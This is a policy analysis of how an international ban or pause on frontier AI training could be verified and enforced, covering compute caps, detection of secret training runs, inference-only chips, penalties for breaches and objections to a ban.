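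A company that pauses alone may lose its customers and its place at the frontier to rivals that carry on. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and investors expect a return on such sums. The companies could pause together, but The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* warns that American antitrust law might treat this as collusion. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed banning the construction of more AI computing power in the United States, according to Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown.

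### Why a compute cap ages

Most proposals for a ban include a compute cap, but a fixed cap becomes weaker every year because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. After three years, the same capability needs 27 times less compute if efficiency improves threefold a year, and 216 times less if it improves sixfold.

The true rate is uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, slightly less than a threefold improvement a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to improvements of about fivefold to 1.8-fold a year. The table applies three rates to the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, which is about 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4.

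| Efficiency gain per year | Time until a run at the cap could match Grok 4 | Cap needed after 3 years to block the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 11 years | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| 6-fold | 3.5 years | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |

Past rates of progress may not hold under a ban. Researchers would lose the large clusters they use to test new methods, which could slow progress, but AI systems that help with research could speed it up.

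Governments could lower the cap as efficiency improves, but they would soon have to police very small clusters. A training run on the 16 unmonitored H100s that MIRI's draft allows would exceed a cap of 3.7 × 10²² FLOP in about ten weeks and a cap of 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in eight days.

A cap on training also misses some improvements. Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities without another training run if it gets more computing time to reason about each question. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that laws based on the scale of training could lose effectiveness just as new methods made AI more dangerous.

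Some researchers would therefore restrict research too. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest tracking key researchers and banning specific lines of work on more efficient training, though they think such a ban would take significant effort to define and police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that monitoring declared chips can't rule out secret research at undeclared sites. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a simpler stopgap, requiring companies to use all their compute for inference (running existing models for customers). Any training would break the rule, so inspectors would not have to measure the size of a training run.

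### Catching a run before it ends

In Syria, inspectors found hidden rockets more than 12 years late and could still watch them being destroyed. A finished AI model is a set of files that its owner can copy and hide in several countries, so destroying the computers that trained it may achieve nothing. Daley writes that a system that detects a run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Governments therefore have to find the run and act before training ends.

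William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If inspectors have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret four-month run, they have a 59% chance of discovering it before it ends. But if governments need two months to respond, inspectors have to discover the run in its first two months, and the chance of that is 36%.

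Investigations of chip smuggling have been much slower. *5G CATS* (2026) describes a case in which American prosecutors charged two people in August 2025 with sending Nvidia chips to China. The alleged shipments began in October 2022, and investigators had to reconstruct them from shipping and payment records.

Detection at declared sites could be faster. Training makes a data centre's power use rise and fall regularly, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can reveal most disguised runs within a day. An operator hiding a run could weaken this test by varying the work in each cycle.

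The time available to respond to a violation may also shrink during a ban. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. A follower that broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to catch the paused leader, but one that broke it after two years would need only 5.74 months. In the model, after 18.9 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

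Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they depend on assumed benefits and costs that nobody has measured. The dates are less convincing than the general point that a pause becomes harder to enforce if it lets both sides accumulate training chips, even if neither side's AI models improve. Starting the pause later could make this problem worse, because a cheat could use the more capable models that existed by then to help develop the next one, as *AI breakout time* argues.

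### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Faster detection usually requires more data, and Daley argues that this can make governments less willing to agree. Suppose Chinese data centres report how many of their chips are in use each hour. With better AI tools, American analysts could combine these reports with satellite images and job advertisements to work out when a laboratory runs its experiments or which sites serve the army. They could also store the reports and learn more from them later.

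Better monitoring technology could make it harder for the United States and China to agree. If China responded by withholding data, the United States would be less sure that China was complying. American opponents of the agreement could use this doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which would increase China's fear of espionage.

This is a version of the transparency–security trade-off that better technology can make worse. Daley gives no example of an agreement that failed for this reason, and the Cold War offers counterevidence, since satellites helped the superpowers agree on missile limits without inspections. But records from a data centre may reveal much of what its owner does, while a satellite image of a missile silo reveals relatively little beyond the silo.

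Daley therefore wants "filterability", meaning that inspectors receive the evidence of compliance without the other secrets, and the host can check what they collected and kept. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but not across a whole monitoring system facing a hostile government. He also suggests that both countries test the tools together before they negotiate. His example is a requirement to declare large training runs in advance, which is much less demanding than a ban. Under a ban, a secret run could put the cheating country far ahead of a rival that had stopped, so both governments would probably want stronger assurance.

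### A substitute for training chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which would run approved models but be impractical for training new ones. Governments would gradually retire the old chips. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want a pause if each can verify that the other is complying. It relies on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips or supply the equipment to make them.

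Inference-only chips would be a deliberate substitute, as sesquisulfide matches were for poisonous ones. AI companies could keep selling access to their existing models, so they would have less reason to cheat. But the chips would be a less complete substitute than the new matches, which did almost everything the old ones did, because they can't be used to train a better model. They would protect much of a company's current income but do less to satisfy an army that wanted an advantage over its rivals.

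Suitable inference-only chips, which would run AI models but not train them, are not ready yet. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes a chip from the Toronto company Taalas with a single model permanently built into its circuits. That model has only 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so at the same density a trillion-parameter model would need 125 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that suitable inference-only chips were one to four years away. It also warned that owners could probably use some existing inference chips for training without much effort.

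Until the new chips were available, governments would have to prevent training on the old ones. One method is to slow the connections between the old chips, because large training runs exchange far more data than inference does. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests replacing cables that carry 400 gigabytes a second between server racks with connections 4,000 times slower. Inspectors would have to make sure nobody restored the fast cables.

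Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, three of the researchers behind the plan, claim in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (also published in English in Mint) that such a pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. That pace matters enormously over ten years. A cheat would gain little by repeating the training of Astra, which already exists, so suppose the secret run needs ten times as much compute. At today's efficiency, it would need about a million chips for several months.

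| Efficiency gain per year | Chips needed after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 170,000 | 53,000 | 2,800 |
| 3-fold | 37,000 | 4,100 | 17 |
| 6-fold | 4,600 | 130 | 1 |

Satellite images may not reveal sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If each chip in the table counts as one H100-equivalent, a threefold annual gain would bring the run below that limit in just over four years. The run would stay above the limit for ten years only if the gain were below about 58% a year, which is less than even the low estimate. Astra's chips were probably more powerful than H100s, but that would add only about a year at the threefold rate.

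A ten-year pause is therefore plausible only if it also slows research, or if governments find and retire almost all the old chips. Both are possible. Researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, and even a few thousand training chips would be harder for a cheat to find as the stock shrank. Eichengreen and his co-authors concede that the pause might fail without a thorough chip census. They also warn that policymakers may lack patience and that existing AI companies could become privileged monopolists.

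The plan does address Gan's problem, because the stock of training chips would shrink instead of doubling every six months. A smaller stock could also make the end of a pause safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning that compute left unused during an agreement could cause very rapid AI progress once the agreement ended.

### Responding to a breach

As Iklé argued, detection deters cheating only if punishment follows. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection. They studied 33 arms control treaties and note that governments tend not to demand challenge inspections when the suspected country has a powerful ally. An automatic trigger would avoid this problem and could save weeks of argument.

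Monitoring software would also produce false alarms. If it checks 500 data centres every day and is wrong once in a thousand checks, inspectors will have to deal with about 180 false alarms a year. Inspectors with the necessary expertise would be hard to hire, since leading AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors. Governments would still need to agree on penalties for any violations the inspectors found.

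Daley suggests penalties that increase in steps, such as stricter inspections followed by loss of access to the other side's markets. A threat to stop selling chips could be powerful against China. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. But *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that export controls govern who acquires chips, not what they do with them. Cutting off sales would not stop a training run on chips that the violator already had. Smuggling also weakens export controls. *5G CATS* cites reports that Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025.

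The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it would have less to withhold if China broke a ban. Selling China inference-only chips during a ban would give China a reason to join and give the United States something to cut off later. The United States could bargain with China over the controls or enforce them strictly, a choice described in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026). A treaty would also need a way to punish the United States, perhaps by restricting its access to refined rare earths, which come from only a few countries.

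The injured country could also suspend the agreement and resume training, as in Gan's model. This threat is credible if the injured country would have time to regain its position, but the cheat may keep its head start and, as Iklé warned, is otherwise no worse off than without a ban. Suspension also restarts the race both countries wanted to avoid. Barnett et al. describe another plan, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's dangerous AI projects. Sabotage might stop a training run in time, but it could start a war, and the attacks on Iran show that force can also end inspections.

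Automatic inspections and penalties agreed in advance are the most promising combination for a training run that lasts only months. Suspension is better as a last resort, because a government that relies on suspension may hesitate to act when the evidence is uncertain.

### Reasons to refuse a ban

A country that expects to win the AI race may see little reason to join a ban. Daley accepts that if a temporary lead could become permanent, even an agreement to announce large training runs in advance would help the follower and hurt the leader. Feith likewise argues that the American advantage in computing power will last only if the United States and its allies protect it.

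American leaders may overestimate how much a slowdown would hurt them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American work. They learn from American companies' models and published methods, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. Similarly, in Gan's model, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. These estimates support a short American pause without China, but not a pause of ten years.

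AI companies could also move training to countries that did not sign a ban, much as the German army moved its pilot training abroad. Suppliers could refuse to sell training chips to those countries, but smugglers have allegedly sent restricted chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The Washington Free Beacon argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop four more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Three of the four never joined the treaty, so their weapons are better evidence that countries can stay out of a treaty than that members will cheat. The Free Beacon argues more convincingly that American protection persuaded allies not to build bombs, but no ally has similar influence over the United States or China.

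Others object that a ban would delay the benefits of AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP) lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the drawbacks, and fear that governments would write bad rules. They propose preparing now but intervening only if automated AI research became dangerous enough. Companies would then move resources to making that research safer or to spreading the use of existing AI.

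Supporters of a pause reply that people have hardly begun to use the models that already exist. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* suggests that current AI could drive years of innovation even if frontier development stopped. In that case, fewer benefits would be lost under a ban, but some cures might still come later. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the lost benefits. If they were large, there would be a strong incentive to train in secret.
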